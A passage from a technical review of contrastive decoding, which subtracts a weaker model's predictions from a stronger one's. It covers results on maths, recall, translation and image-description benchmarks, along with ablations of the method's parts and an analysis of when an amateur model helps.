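| SVAMP (word problems) | 27.3 → 31.5 | 39.4 → 43.1 | 55.9 → 59.3 | 69.1 → 67.8 |
| AQuA (algebra, five options) | 21.0 → 19.0 | 18.1 → 16.0 | 23.8 → 29.8 | 33.3 → 36.9 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 3.0 → 2.9 | 4.2 → 3.8 | 6.9 → 8.1 | 10.6 → 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.0 → 37.3 | 60.4 → 58.5 | 66.4 → 62.8 | 77.5 → 77.1 |
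| StrategyQA | 59.2 → 58.3 | 64.5 → 65.5 | 68.7 → 67.6 | 69.5 → 71.5 |

The two smaller models scored at about chance level, 20%, on AQuA. The method made almost no difference on MATH. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, and so can't help with problems that are far beyond both. That doesn't explain the results on CommonsenseQA, where the experts did fairly well without the method but all four scored lower with it.

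Contrastive decoding also works with self-consistency, here a vote over 20 sampled solutions. On GSM8K, voting alone raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 51.0% to 68.0%, and voting over solutions sampled with contrastive decoding raised it to 74.0%. Voting improves accuracy far more than contrastive decoding does, but it takes about twenty times as much computation.

### Ranking ready-made answers

On eight multiple-choice tests, the program scored each possible answer, adjusted for length, and picked the highest-scoring one, so the models generated no text. LLaMA-65B gained most on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Its score rose from 84.2 to 87.4 at β = 0.5 and to 88.0 at β = 1, both above PaLM 2-Large (86.8) and GPT-3.5 (85.5). On ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions, its score rose from 56.1 to 59.5 at β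 = 0.5.

The other six scores moved by a point or less at that setting, so the average of all eight rose only from 72.4 to 73.5. (The paper prints 74.9, but its columns average 73.5.) HellaSwag may suit the method unusually well, because a language model wrote its wrong endings. Penalizing text that a small model rates as likely could identify those endings without any better understanding of the scene.

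### Where the gain on mathematics comes from

O'Brien and Lewis read the solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and sorted the wrong ones by their main fault.

| Main fault | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| All wrong answers | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that contrastive decoding improves reasoning but makes calculation worse. The table only weakly supports this, since the totals differ by only two problems and no row differs by more than four. The sample also shows little of the gain it is meant to explain, which is about six points on the full test.

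A separate test gives some support to the part about arithmetic. The researchers gave the models bare multiplication and subtraction problems with numbers of up to four digits, and all four expert models did very slightly worse with contrastive decoding (the 65B model's score fell from 58.4% to 57.6%). At the least, better calculation can't be the source of the gain.

In a larger comparison, with about 26,000 sampled solutions from each method, contrastive decoding raised the share of correct solutions from 44.6% to 51.1%. The average length hardly changed (215 characters against 217), and neither did the share in the expected format, so length and formatting don't explain the gain. However, the solutions repeated fewer words and phrases from the question. Restating the question adds nothing to a solution, and a small model may well do it when it can't find the next step, so subtracting that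 model's predictions would discourage it. This is a plausible explanation for the gain, but the evidence is only that copying fell and accuracy rose together. ROSCOE scores, an automatic measure of reasoning quality, did not differ significantly between the methods' greedy solutions.

With sampling, the size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Sampling with contrastive decoding solved 51.1% of problems, which is 6.5 points more than plain sampling but almost the same as the 51.0% the expert alone solved with greedy decoding. The main GSM8K results avoid this problem because both sides of the comparison used greedy decoding. Part of the gain over plain sampling could come from the plausibility constraint alone, which a later section discusses.

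The same difficulty arises in research on models that describe images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) compared plain sampling, greedy decoding and a method that subtracts the scores the same model gives for a distorted image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a measure of how often captions mention absent objects was 31.2 with sampling, 28.8 with the subtraction and 22.8 with greedy decoding. The paper concludes that the reported benefit comes from moving closer to greedy decoding, not from the contrast. This method contrasts two images within one model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to contrasting large and small language models, but it is a good reason to check the baseline for any reported gain.

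Finally, the gain on GSM8K depends on the model writing out its reasoning. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, contrastive decoding brought no consistent improvement. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the problems may be too hard for the expert without written reasoning, since LLaMA-65B solves only 13.5% of them that way. The subtraction may also have nothing to improve in a bare answer, because the model has no next step to choose and no opportunity to copy the question.

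### Losses on factual recall

Scores fell on two tests that require recalling a fact, with no written reasoning. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short answers, went from 72.2 to 69.9, and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, went from 60.0 to 57.8.

TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers are incomplete, so O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method. They judged 49 of the standard decoding answers and 46 of the contrastive decoding answers to be correct. Adjusting for this raises the scores to roughly 85.8 and 83.7, and the gap stays about the same.

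They did not test the cause, but the formula suggests one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models must name the capital of Australia. The expert gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45 and "Melbourne" 0.25. The amateur has also learned the right answer and gives "Canberra" 0.40 and "Melbourne" 0.05. At β = 0.5, "Canberra" scores 0.45 × √1.125 = 0.48 and "Melbourne" scores 0.25 × √5 = 0.56. The expert alone would have answered correctly, but the subtraction makes the answer wrong, which is the "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues described.

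The subtraction can also help. If both models favor a common mistake, with the amateur giving "Sydney" 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.20 and the expert giving them 0.45 and 0.40, then "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney", 0.57 to 0.43. The overall effect on recall depends on whether a small model's confident guesses are more often right or wrong. For facts that appear often in the training text, they are probably more often right, so we should expect a net loss. A changed token is also more likely to ruin a short answer, which the first token or two usually settle, than a written solution, which can take a different route and still reach the right number.

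### Independent tests on Llama models

Shi and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test in 2024 with Llama 2, using TinyLlama as the amateur. The last column gives the best score among the 13 other decoding methods they tried, with one solution per problem.

| Expert | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 13.9 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 28.8 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
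| Llama 2 70B, base | 57.4 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 24.8 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 34.6 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 51.9 | 52.2 | 53.9 |

For base models, this is solid confirmation from a different team. They found gains of 3 to 7 points, which grew with the size of the expert, and no other method did better at the two larger sizes. They chose the best β for each dataset, which inflates the method's scores, but they tuned the other methods the same way.

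With the chat models, the gain shrinks to 2 points or less, and some form of beam search beats contrastive decoding at every size. The chat model's predictions are narrower than the base model's, as they were on news text, so the subtraction can change less. Their entropy on GSM8K was 0.27, compared with 1.05 for the base model. Because TinyLlama is a base model, contrasting it with a chat expert includes the effects of fine-tuning as well as size.

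Outside mathematics the gains were small. Across 11 tests with the 7B base model, covering code, mathematics, summaries, translation and commonsense, contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding on seven. Only GSM8K and StrategyQA (60.8 to 63.7) improved by more than about a point. A related method that needs less computation, "frustratingly simple decoding", did better overall. It subtracts the predictions of a model that counts phrases in the text so far, much like the phrase-counting amateur that Li and colleagues had described. One version beat contrastive decoding on nine of the 11 tests and ran about as fast as greedy decoding. The two exceptions were GSM8K and StrategyQA, so a second neural network may be worth the extra computation only on problems that take several steps.

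Contrastive decoding slightly improved factual accuracy in longer answers. On FActScore, which checks the separate facts in an answer, it raised the 7B chat model's score from 44.7 to 46.1, though beam search reached 47.8. The harm to short quiz answers therefore doesn't necessarily extend to facts in longer text.

Not everyone reproduced the gain on GSM8K. *DoLa* (2023) tests ordinary contrastive decoding as a baseline for its own method, which subtracts the scores of an earlier layer of the same network. The amateurs were OpenLLaMA and Sheared-LLaMA models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest amateurs did best, but most of the scores only matched plain decoding, and only the 33B expert improved on it. The OpenLLaMA amateurs may have hurt the results because they came from outside the LLaMA family, although TinyLlama also came from outside it and worked for Shi and colleagues. The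 search over β may explain some of the difference.

Evidence from other model families is limited. O'Brien and Lewis tested FLAN-T5, a Google family with GSM8K among its training tasks, and accuracy rose from 16.4% to 17.4%. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports only a slight gain on GSM8K, to 28.43%, when a fine-tuned expert was paired with a small amateur. The gain was larger with a stronger amateur, which is the reverse of the usual finding.

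### Summarization and translation

Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that contrastive decoding did not suit summarization. They used a small BART model, fine-tuned to write summaries, as the amateur. The summaries scored lower than those from ordinary beam search on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. They argued that both models already assign the highest probability to good summaries, so the amateur has no undesirable tendency worth subtracting.

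Shi and colleagues found no such loss. For the 7B base model, ROUGE rose from 27.2 to 27.4 on one set of news articles and from 23.4 to 23.7 on another. But they could set β as low as 0.1, which nearly removes the amateur's influence, so a result close to greedy decoding was almost guaranteed. Even so, translation got slightly worse in three of four directions (German to English fell from 28.8 to 28.4 on BLEU, another measure of overlap). The two studies are consistent if the subtraction helps little on these tasks and does harm when it is strong.

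*Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models* (Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch, 2024) tested which amateur models help in translation. It focused on hallucinations, rare but serious failures in which a translation is fluent or repetitive and has little to do with the source sentence. The experiments used M2M translation models on 21 language pairs, mostly involving languages with limited training data. The expert had 1.2 billion parameters. One amateur was a smaller M2M model with 418 million parameters, and the others were copies of the expert with little or no access to the source sentence. The table gives average COMET scores, an automatic rating of translation quality, for the sentences on which the expert had hallucinated and for the rest. The averages exclude translation to and from Pashto, where hallucinations were far more common.

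| Amateur | Hallucinated sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (expert alone) | 54.4 | 80.8 |
| Smaller model | 54.2 | 71.8 |
| Same model, source almost hidden | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Same model, no source | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Smaller model, lighter subtraction when the expert is confident | 57.8 | 80.1 |

Subtracting the smaller model did not reduce hallucinations, and it badly damaged good translations. Subtracting a copy of the expert that could not see the source text repaired many of the failures. By an automatic count over all 21 language pairs, this method cut hallucinations from 2,052 to 839. It still lowered scores on ordinary sentences by 2.6 points, and Waldendorf and colleagues advise using it only after a detector has flagged a translation.

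A translation model hallucinates when it neglects the source, and a copy of the model without the source has that fault and few others. The smaller model mostly translates correctly, so subtracting its predictions mostly penalizes correct words. The test settings were unfavorable to the smaller-model method, however. The expert was only about three times as large as the amateur, compared with 43 times for LLaMA-65B, and the amateur's weight was 0.75, more than twice the usual weight in the LLaMA experiments. In the last row, the lighter subtraction removed nearly all the damage and raised the score on hallucinated sentences by 3.4 points.

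*Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) likewise uses a single model, and subtracts the scores the model gives when a random sentence replaces the source. Together with a companion method for output in the wrong language, this cut very poor translations by 67% to 83% on average across 57 translation directions. In Waldendorf and colleagues' comparison, the random-source method repaired hallucinations about as well as hiding the source, and scores for ordinary sentences did not fall (77.3 before and 77.5 after).

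### Models of 2025 and 2026

The LLaMA results date from a time when a good open model got half the problems wrong on a school mathematics test. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model half the size of LLaMA-65B, solves 81% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. There is little direct evidence on whether contrastive decoding makes such a model more accurate.

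*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original arrangement. It pairs Llama 3.1 8B with a 1B model and Qwen3-8B with a 1.7B model. A third pair contrasts a fine-tuned model with a base model of the same size. The paper is about speed, and it uses accuracy mainly to check that a faster version matches ordinary contrastive decoding.

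At 64% of positions in answers to GSM8K and a general knowledge test, the two models' probabilities for the chosen token differed by a factor of less than 1.3. The difference exceeded a factor of 2.7 at 19% of positions. At β = 0.5, a factor of 1.3 changes a token's score by about 14%, which affects the choice only when two candidates have nearly equal scores. These measurements suggest that the subtraction can change few choices with these model pairs, so any benefit has to come from a minority of tokens.

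Contrastive decoding slows generation. On GSM8K, the Llama expert alone ran 1.27 times as fast as it did with the amateur. In the same test, a new drafting technique made contrastive decoding 1.75 times as fast as before, but it made the expert alone 2.55 times as fast, so contrastive decoding remained slower.

*LightReasoner* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding takes a lot of computation and needs a large gap in ability between the models. It instead trains the large model on the disagreements between expert and amateur, so the large model can then run alone. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) still uses subtraction during generation, here for competition mathematics, but contrasts a reasoning model's predictions with those the same model makes when given an altered version of its context.

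Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, do use a small model to steer a large reasoning model, in a way that avoids penalizing what the small model knows. Reasoning models often go on checking an answer long after they have found it. At each step of the reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B reads the text so far twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The difference goes into the scores of Qwen3-32B:

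s = s_large + 5 · (s_brief − s_verbose)

The small model appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its weakness in mathematics largely cancels, leaving its influence on when the reasoning stops. Across 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, the large model's reasoning became 31% shorter. Accuracy went from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen treat as no change. In correct solutions, between 65% and 89% of the tokens saved came after the right answer had first appeared. Asking Qwen3-32B to be brief saved almost as much on several of the tests. The same request shortened reasoning by only 8% in EXAONE-4.0 and 14% in Granite-4.2, compared with 25% and 40% when a small model from the same family steered them.

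## Controlled changes to the weak model and to the method's parts

The method Li and colleagues tested in 2022 combined a small amateur model, an amateur temperature, a prompt withheld from the amateur, a plausibility constraint and a beam search. Scores for the whole combination can't show which part improved the text, so researchers have swapped the amateur for other weak models, or removed one part and kept the rest.

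### Size, temperature and family

Li and colleagues paired different sizes of GPT-2 as expert and amateur, then did the same with OPT. Within each family, diversity and MAUVE rose as the gap in size widened, and the best pair was the largest expert with the smallest amateur. Text quality fell when they reversed the roles and subtracted a larger model's scores from a smaller one's. Pairing a model with itself produced highly repetitive text, even with the constraint and beam search still in place, so those two parts don't prevent repetition on their own.

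A weaker amateur isn't always better. A trigram model predicts each token only from the two before it, which makes it far weaker than GPT-2 small. Text generated with a trigram amateur had a MAUVE score of only 0.73, whereas nucleus sampling from GPT-2 XL, which uses no amateur, scored at least 0.87 on every kind of text. Li and colleagues explain that a trigram model makes too many mistakes of its own for its scores to single out the expert's faults. The phrase-counting model in "frustratingly simple decoding" works well as an amateur, probably because it strongly predicts repetition, the fault to be corrected.

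The amateur temperature τ mattered less. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 all gave good text, but higher values made it repetitive. The usual LLaMA setting, β = 0.5, corresponds to τ = 3, outside that range. The light subtraction that suits mathematics is therefore probably too weak to prevent repetition in stories.

The amateur can also come from a different model family than the expert. With GPT-J as the expert and GPT-2 small as the amateur, MAUVE was 0.93 and diversity 0.91, slightly better than the 0.92 and 0.89 that GPT-2 XL reached on Wikipedia. The improvement may come from GPT-J's size rather than from mixing families, since GPT-J is about four times as large as GPT-2 XL.

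### An amateur trained on the expert's loops

If the best amateur is the one that best shows the expert's faults, it should be possible to train a model to show them. In an appendix, Li and colleagues generated repetitive text by continuing Wikipedia prompts with the expert and beam search, then tuned a GPT-2 model to imitate it. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a short prefix, equivalent to ten tokens in front of the text.

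The trained amateur helped most with stories, where GPT-2 XL with the standard amateur was most repetitive. Diversity rose from 0.83 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of nucleus sampling, though MAUVE fell from 0.94 to 0.90. Readers judging fluency favored nucleus sampling over contrastive decoding by 49.0% to 40.4% with the standard amateur, but favored contrastive decoding by 46.0% to 38.4% with the trained one. On news and Wikipedia, the automatic scores barely changed. The experiment is small, but it changed the amateur's faults without using a smaller model, and the fault it targeted became rarer in the output.

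### Large amateurs with little training

In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis found that a 7-billion-parameter (7B) LLaMA model was a poor amateur for the 65-billion-parameter expert. They then tried earlier training checkpoints of the 7B model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, with β fixed at 0.5.

| Amateur for LLaMA-65B | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| 1.5B, fully trained | 56.8 |
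| 7B, after 130 billion tokens | 57.0 |
| 7B, after 300 billion tokens | 56.8 |
| 7B, after 1.3 trillion tokens | 49.9 |
| 65B itself, shown wrong worked examples | 52.0 |

After a tenth of its training, the 7B model was as good an amateur as the 1.5B model, but it was useless once fully trained. Its size didn't change, so size can't explain the difference. In their extrapolation account, Chang and colleagues attribute poor results to noise when the two models are too close in size, but the early 7B versions were as close to the expert in size as the final one and worked well. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the subtraction acts like one more step of training, because it emphasizes whatever a model learns late. They left the partly trained models out of their main results in case the effect depended on the order of the training data.

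The last row of the table uses no second model. The researchers put wrong solutions from the 7B model in the prompt as worked examples, hoping that the expert would imitate the mistakes and so serve as its own amateur. The gain was only a point, and combining the wrong examples with the small amateur gave 54.7, less than the small amateur alone. LLaMA-65B still solved 41.3% of problems with the wrong examples, compared with 13.5% when the examples contained no reasoning, so this amateur was nearly as good as the expert and left little to subtract.

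This matters for current models because recent families often lack a very small model. OPT-13B is about 100 times as large as its amateur, and LLaMA-65B is 43 times as large. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used ratios of about 5 and 8 in their main experiments and about 9 in a further test, which paired Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. The last ratio is close to the one between LLaMA-65B and the fully trained 7B amateur that failed on GSM8K. Their paper is about speed, so it doesn't show whether these amateurs improve the answers.

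### Three kinds of amateur in one experiment

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compared several ways of weakening a model under the same conditions, using an expert with only 100 million parameters. The amateur was a smaller model, an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), or the expert with part of its attention mechanism randomly disabled. Each pair generated about 100 million tokens. New models then trained on a mixture of 70% original and 30% generated text, with ten repetitions for each mixture.

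The table gives the average improvement over training on the original text alone, across seven tests of grammar, knowledge and similarity to human reading. Each amateur in the table is the best of its kind.

| Source of the generated text | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.96% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 200 | 3.65% |
| Contrast with a model 20 times smaller | 3.55% |
| Contrast with 70% of attention disabled | 3.29% |
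| Contrast with an early checkpoint | 4.90% |
| Early checkpoint and top-k, k = 200 | 5.69% |

The early checkpoint was the best amateur, while using the small model as the amateur did no better than top-k sampling. Differences of half a point are weak evidence, because the average consists of relative changes, and two of the tests have such low scores that a tiny absolute change becomes a large relative one. The models were also very small, and the experiment measured how useful the text was for training, not how well it read. Still, the result agrees with the LLaMA finding that a model early in its training can replace a small one.

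An early layer can serve as the amateur, as an early checkpoint can. The 2023 method DoLa uses an intermediate layer of the expert. It passes that layer's output through the final layer's scoring step to get the logits to subtract. At each token, it compares several layers and chooses the one whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. DoLa doesn't require training a second model or holding one in memory, and the expert and amateur always share a vocabulary. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies the same technique to models that process recordings.

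### Fine-tuned models

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, compared amateurs for models fine-tuned on small datasets. They trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Chinese law, mathematics or logic questions, going through the data twice. They saved a copy after the first pass (the early model) and another after the second (the fine-tuned model). Then they made a stronger model without further training, by moving every weight a little further in the direction it had moved during the second pass:

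w_extrapolated = w_fine-tuned + μ · (w_fine-tuned − w_early)

This has the same form as contrastive decoding, but it combines weights instead of logits. μ sets how far to extrapolate. The experiments used the extrapolated model as the expert and varied the amateur. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The main results for this model are averages over ten training runs.

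| Model or pair | Law | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7B alone | 69.03 | 57.12 | 66.67 |
| Extrapolated 7B alone | 69.46 | 57.79 | 67.60 |
| Extrapolated 7B minus fine-tuned 7B | 70.25 | 58.71 | 68.07 |
| Extrapolated 7B minus fine-tuned 1.5B | 69.60 | 49.39 | 67.91 |

The fine-tuned model of the same size was the better amateur on all three subjects. The smaller one gave slight gains on law and logic, but in two runs on mathematics it lowered accuracy from about 57% to about 16%. If its mathematics score of 49.39 is also an average of ten runs, these two runs account for the whole drop, because the other eight averaged about 57.7, practically the same as with no amateur.

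Among amateurs of the expert's own size, the one closest to the expert worked best. The early model gave little or no benefit, and the original model, before any fine-tuning, often lowered accuracy below that of the fine-tuned model alone. This looks like the opposite of the LLaMA result, where the partly trained amateurs worked and the fully trained one didn't. Tao and colleagues argue that a few training steps on scarce data can greatly change a model's mistakes. The 7B LLaMA model had already been trained on 130 billion tokens at its earliest checkpoint, so its mistakes were more likely to be ordinary language-model mistakes.

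A model before fine-tuning can still be the right amateur when researchers want to capture the difference that fine-tuning makes. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts the base version of a model from the instruction-tuned version to generate training examples that emphasize instruction-following over general knowledge.

### Shared errors and a gap

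Tao and colleagues also offer a simple calculation that makes sense of most of these results. Suppose an ideal model would give each token a certain logit. The expert's logit differs from it by a random error of typical size ε, and the amateur's by an error k times as large. Contrastive decoding multiplies the expert's logit by 1 + β and subtracts β times the amateur's, so the errors combine in the same way:

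error = (1 + β) · error_exp − β · error_ama

If the amateur makes exactly the same errors as the expert but k times larger, the result is 1 − β(k − 1) times the expert's error. With β = 0.5 and k = 2, subtraction halves the error. If the two models' errors are unrelated, nothing cancels, and the typical size of the combined error is

ε · √[(1 + β)² + β²k²]

For the same β and k this is 1.8ε, so subtraction makes the logits much worse.

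Tao and colleagues work out only these two extremes, but the same reasoning covers the cases between them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical patterns, subtraction reduces the typical error only if

ρ > (2 + β + βk²) / [2(1 + β)k]

The table gives this minimum correlation for a few values.

| Size of the amateur's errors (k) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
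|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the expert's | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2 times | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 times | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 5 times | 0.68 | 1.00 | impossible |

For subtraction to help, an amateur that is almost as good as the expert has to share nearly all of the expert's errors. This fits the failure of the fully trained 7B LLaMA as an amateur. A very poor amateur's errors also have to be highly correlated with the expert's, because subtraction overshoots, and a trigram model is both very poor and unlike the expert. The last column fits another result on GSM8K, where β = 1 hurt LLaMA-65B but still helped the smaller experts, which were closer to the amateur.

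Nobody appears to have measured k or ρ for real language models. The calculation also treats all tokens alike, although a wrong logit matters only if it changes which token the program picks. Its description of a good amateur still agrees with the image experiments of Karras and colleagues, in which guidance failed when the two models had different kinds of damage. An amateur needs to share the expert's faults and have them more strongly. A small model from the same family often meets both conditions, so it is a convenient choice, but other models can meet them too.

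### Removing parts of the original method

The other kind of experiment keeps the amateur and removes another part of the method. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL, and the table shows their results on Wikipedia text.

| Version | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, no amateur | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Full contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Amateur sees the whole prompt | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
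| Sampling instead of beam search | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| No plausibility constraint | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Removing the constraint raised perplexity from about 18 to about 200,000. That is about four times the perplexity of a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Giving the amateur the whole prompt does much less harm, but it changes how the 2022 coherence scores should be read. The two models then differ only in size, and coherence on Wikipedia falls from 0.69 to 0.60, just above nucleus sampling's 0.57. It also falls from 0.69 to 0.63 on news and from 0.64 to 0.53 on stories. Withholding part of the prompt therefore accounts for 61% to 75% of contrastive decoding's lead over nucleus sampling in coherence. Most of its lead in MAUVE also disappears, shrinking to 0.03 on news and 0.01 on Wikipedia, and on stories nucleus sampling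 moves ahead by 0.01.

Readers found the full method more coherent in 42.4% of comparisons and the version with the whole prompt more coherent in 40.4%. For fluency, the figures were 36.4% and 35.4%. Withholding the prompt therefore raised the automatic scores without making the text noticeably better to readers. This supports the idea that the difference in size matters. Readers had strongly preferred the full method to nucleus sampling for coherence, so they would probably have preferred the version with the whole prompt too, though the study didn't test this directly.

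Replacing the beam search with sampling harmed the text more. In the sampling version, the program turns the contrast into probabilities and draws from the tokens that pass the constraint. Readers preferred the search version for fluency, by 43.4% to 23.2% with GPT-2 XL and 47.5% to 39.4% with OPT-13B. They also preferred it for coherence, by 53.5% to 42.4% with GPT-2 XL and 46.5% to 37.4% with OPT-13B. Although sampling is random, it gave less diverse text than the search (0.81 against 0.89 on Wikipedia), probably because the search consistently rejects a repetitive token with a low contrast, while a sampler sometimes draws it, and one repeated phrase makes the next more probable. Stories from GPT-2 XL were the exception, with a diversity of 0.90 under sampling and 0.83 under search.

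### The constraint on its own

The constraint is essential to the original method, but it could be responsible for some of the benefit because, like other forms of truncation, it can improve sampled text even without an amateur. Whether this can explain a given result depends on how the program chooses tokens.

In greedy decoding, the constraint alone has no effect because the expert's top token always passes. All of LLaMA-65B's gain over greedy decoding on GSM8K must therefore come from the subtraction. The evidence from beam search is nearly as clear. A very high τ leaves little except the constraint and the search, and with this setting Li and colleagues got repetitive text.

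The constraint can make a difference when solutions are sampled. O'Brien and Lewis sampled solutions to GSM8K problems with α = 0.1 and β = 0, which keeps the constraint and switches off the subtraction. With one solution per problem, this did better than plain sampling, because the output was closer to what greedy decoding would give. When they took a majority vote over many solutions, the constraint alone no longer helped, because the vote already discards the occasional bad samples that the constraint prevents. Full contrastive decoding kept its advantage under majority voting.

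The experiment on synthetic training data included the same control and led to a similar conclusion. Text sampled with the constraint alone improved the average by only 0.66%, less than plain sampling did. On a test of keeping track of objects in a story, models trained without generated text scored 27.8. Models scored 28.1 with plain samples added, 25.5 with samples made using the constraint alone, and 30.4 with samples made using both the constraint and the subtraction. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* therefore attributes the gain to the subtraction. The constraint probably made the samples less varied, which is a disadvantage in training data.

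### Tests on models that describe images

The evidence that casts the most doubt on contrastive decoding comes from models that answer questions about pictures. Such models sometimes mention objects that aren't there, and several popular methods use contrastive decoding to try to prevent this. The expert and the amateur are the same model, but the amateur receives a picture with added noise, a misleading instruction, or only the least informative parts of the picture. These changes are meant to make the amateur guess from habit, for instance by assuming that a kitchen contains a fridge, so that subtracting its scores from the expert's removes the guess.

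Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the reported improvements have other causes, including the constraint. In their example, a model asked whether a picture contains a cell phone gives "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities would produce "Yes" about once in eleven tries. The constraint excludes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the top one. The cutoff here is 9.12%, so "Yes" is excluded and the model always answers correctly, even without the amateur.

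They measured this on three models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. Compared with plain sampling, subtraction with a noisy picture raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the constraint alone raised it by 1.2 to 1.6. They attribute nearly all of the gain to the constraint. That is too strong for the noisy-picture method, where the constraint's share ranges from 52% to 93% by their own figures, but it is fair for the other two methods, where the constraint alone did at least as well in 17 of 18 comparisons.

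Their other explanation covers greedy decoding, where the constraint can't help. The LLaVA-1.5 7B model answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of questions when given a noisy picture, compared with 39.2% when given a clear one. Subtracting the noisy-picture scores therefore shifted every answer towards "Yes". The right answer was "Yes" half the time, so this raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set of questions, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues then dropped the amateur and changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. On the first set of questions, this crude rule reached 89.6% accuracy, higher than contrastive decoding.

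A year later, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* extended the criticism to captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that is not in the picture.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 33.5 |
| Constraint and subtraction (noisy picture) | 57.2 | 33.5 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 29.7 |
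| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 29.4 |

Here the subtraction did harm because it cancelled the benefit of the constraint. Qwen2.5-VL showed the same pattern, with an error rate of 23.5% for the constraint alone and 28.8% with the subtraction added. The researchers also replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average and spread, which cut LLaVA's error rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

To find the reason, they used a simple classifier to detect from LLaVA's internal activity whether an object was in the picture. It worked almost as well when the model received the damaged input. Most of the relevant information was therefore present on both sides of the subtraction and cancelled out. Adding the same constant to the "Yes" score for every question gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods.

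### Contrasts that do help

These two studies go too far if we take them as a verdict on every damaged input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that the constraint distorts the usual benchmarks, and found that switching it on reduced errors for all four methods they tried. They then measured the subtraction by itself. Each of 2,000 pictures came with five possible objects, and they recorded the logits before the constraint could remove anything. Their measure asks whether the subtraction helps the right object more than the wrong ones:

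margin = (s_exp − s_ama for the right object) − (s_exp − s_ama for a wrong object)

If the margin is positive, subtraction makes the right object more likely relative to the wrong one. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions with one right answer. Without an amateur, its sampled answers were right 71.1% of the time.

| What the amateur receives | Questions with a positive margin | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 3 |
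|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy picture | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Least informative parts of the picture | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Picture features altered using attention | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The noisy picture worked poorly as the amateur, as the other two studies had also found. The last method helped on almost every question, and it used no constraint that could explain the gain. A stronger contrast improved the reliable methods and worsened the unreliable ones, because it enlarges every change, right or wrong. Part of the gain may come from sharper probabilities, since the accuracy figures are for sampled answers and greedy decoding might also have beaten 71.1%, but this can't explain the direction of the margins.

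A contrast that works for one model can fail for another. With InstructBLIP 13B, the misleading instruction gave a positive margin on 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

### From damaged pictures to smaller models

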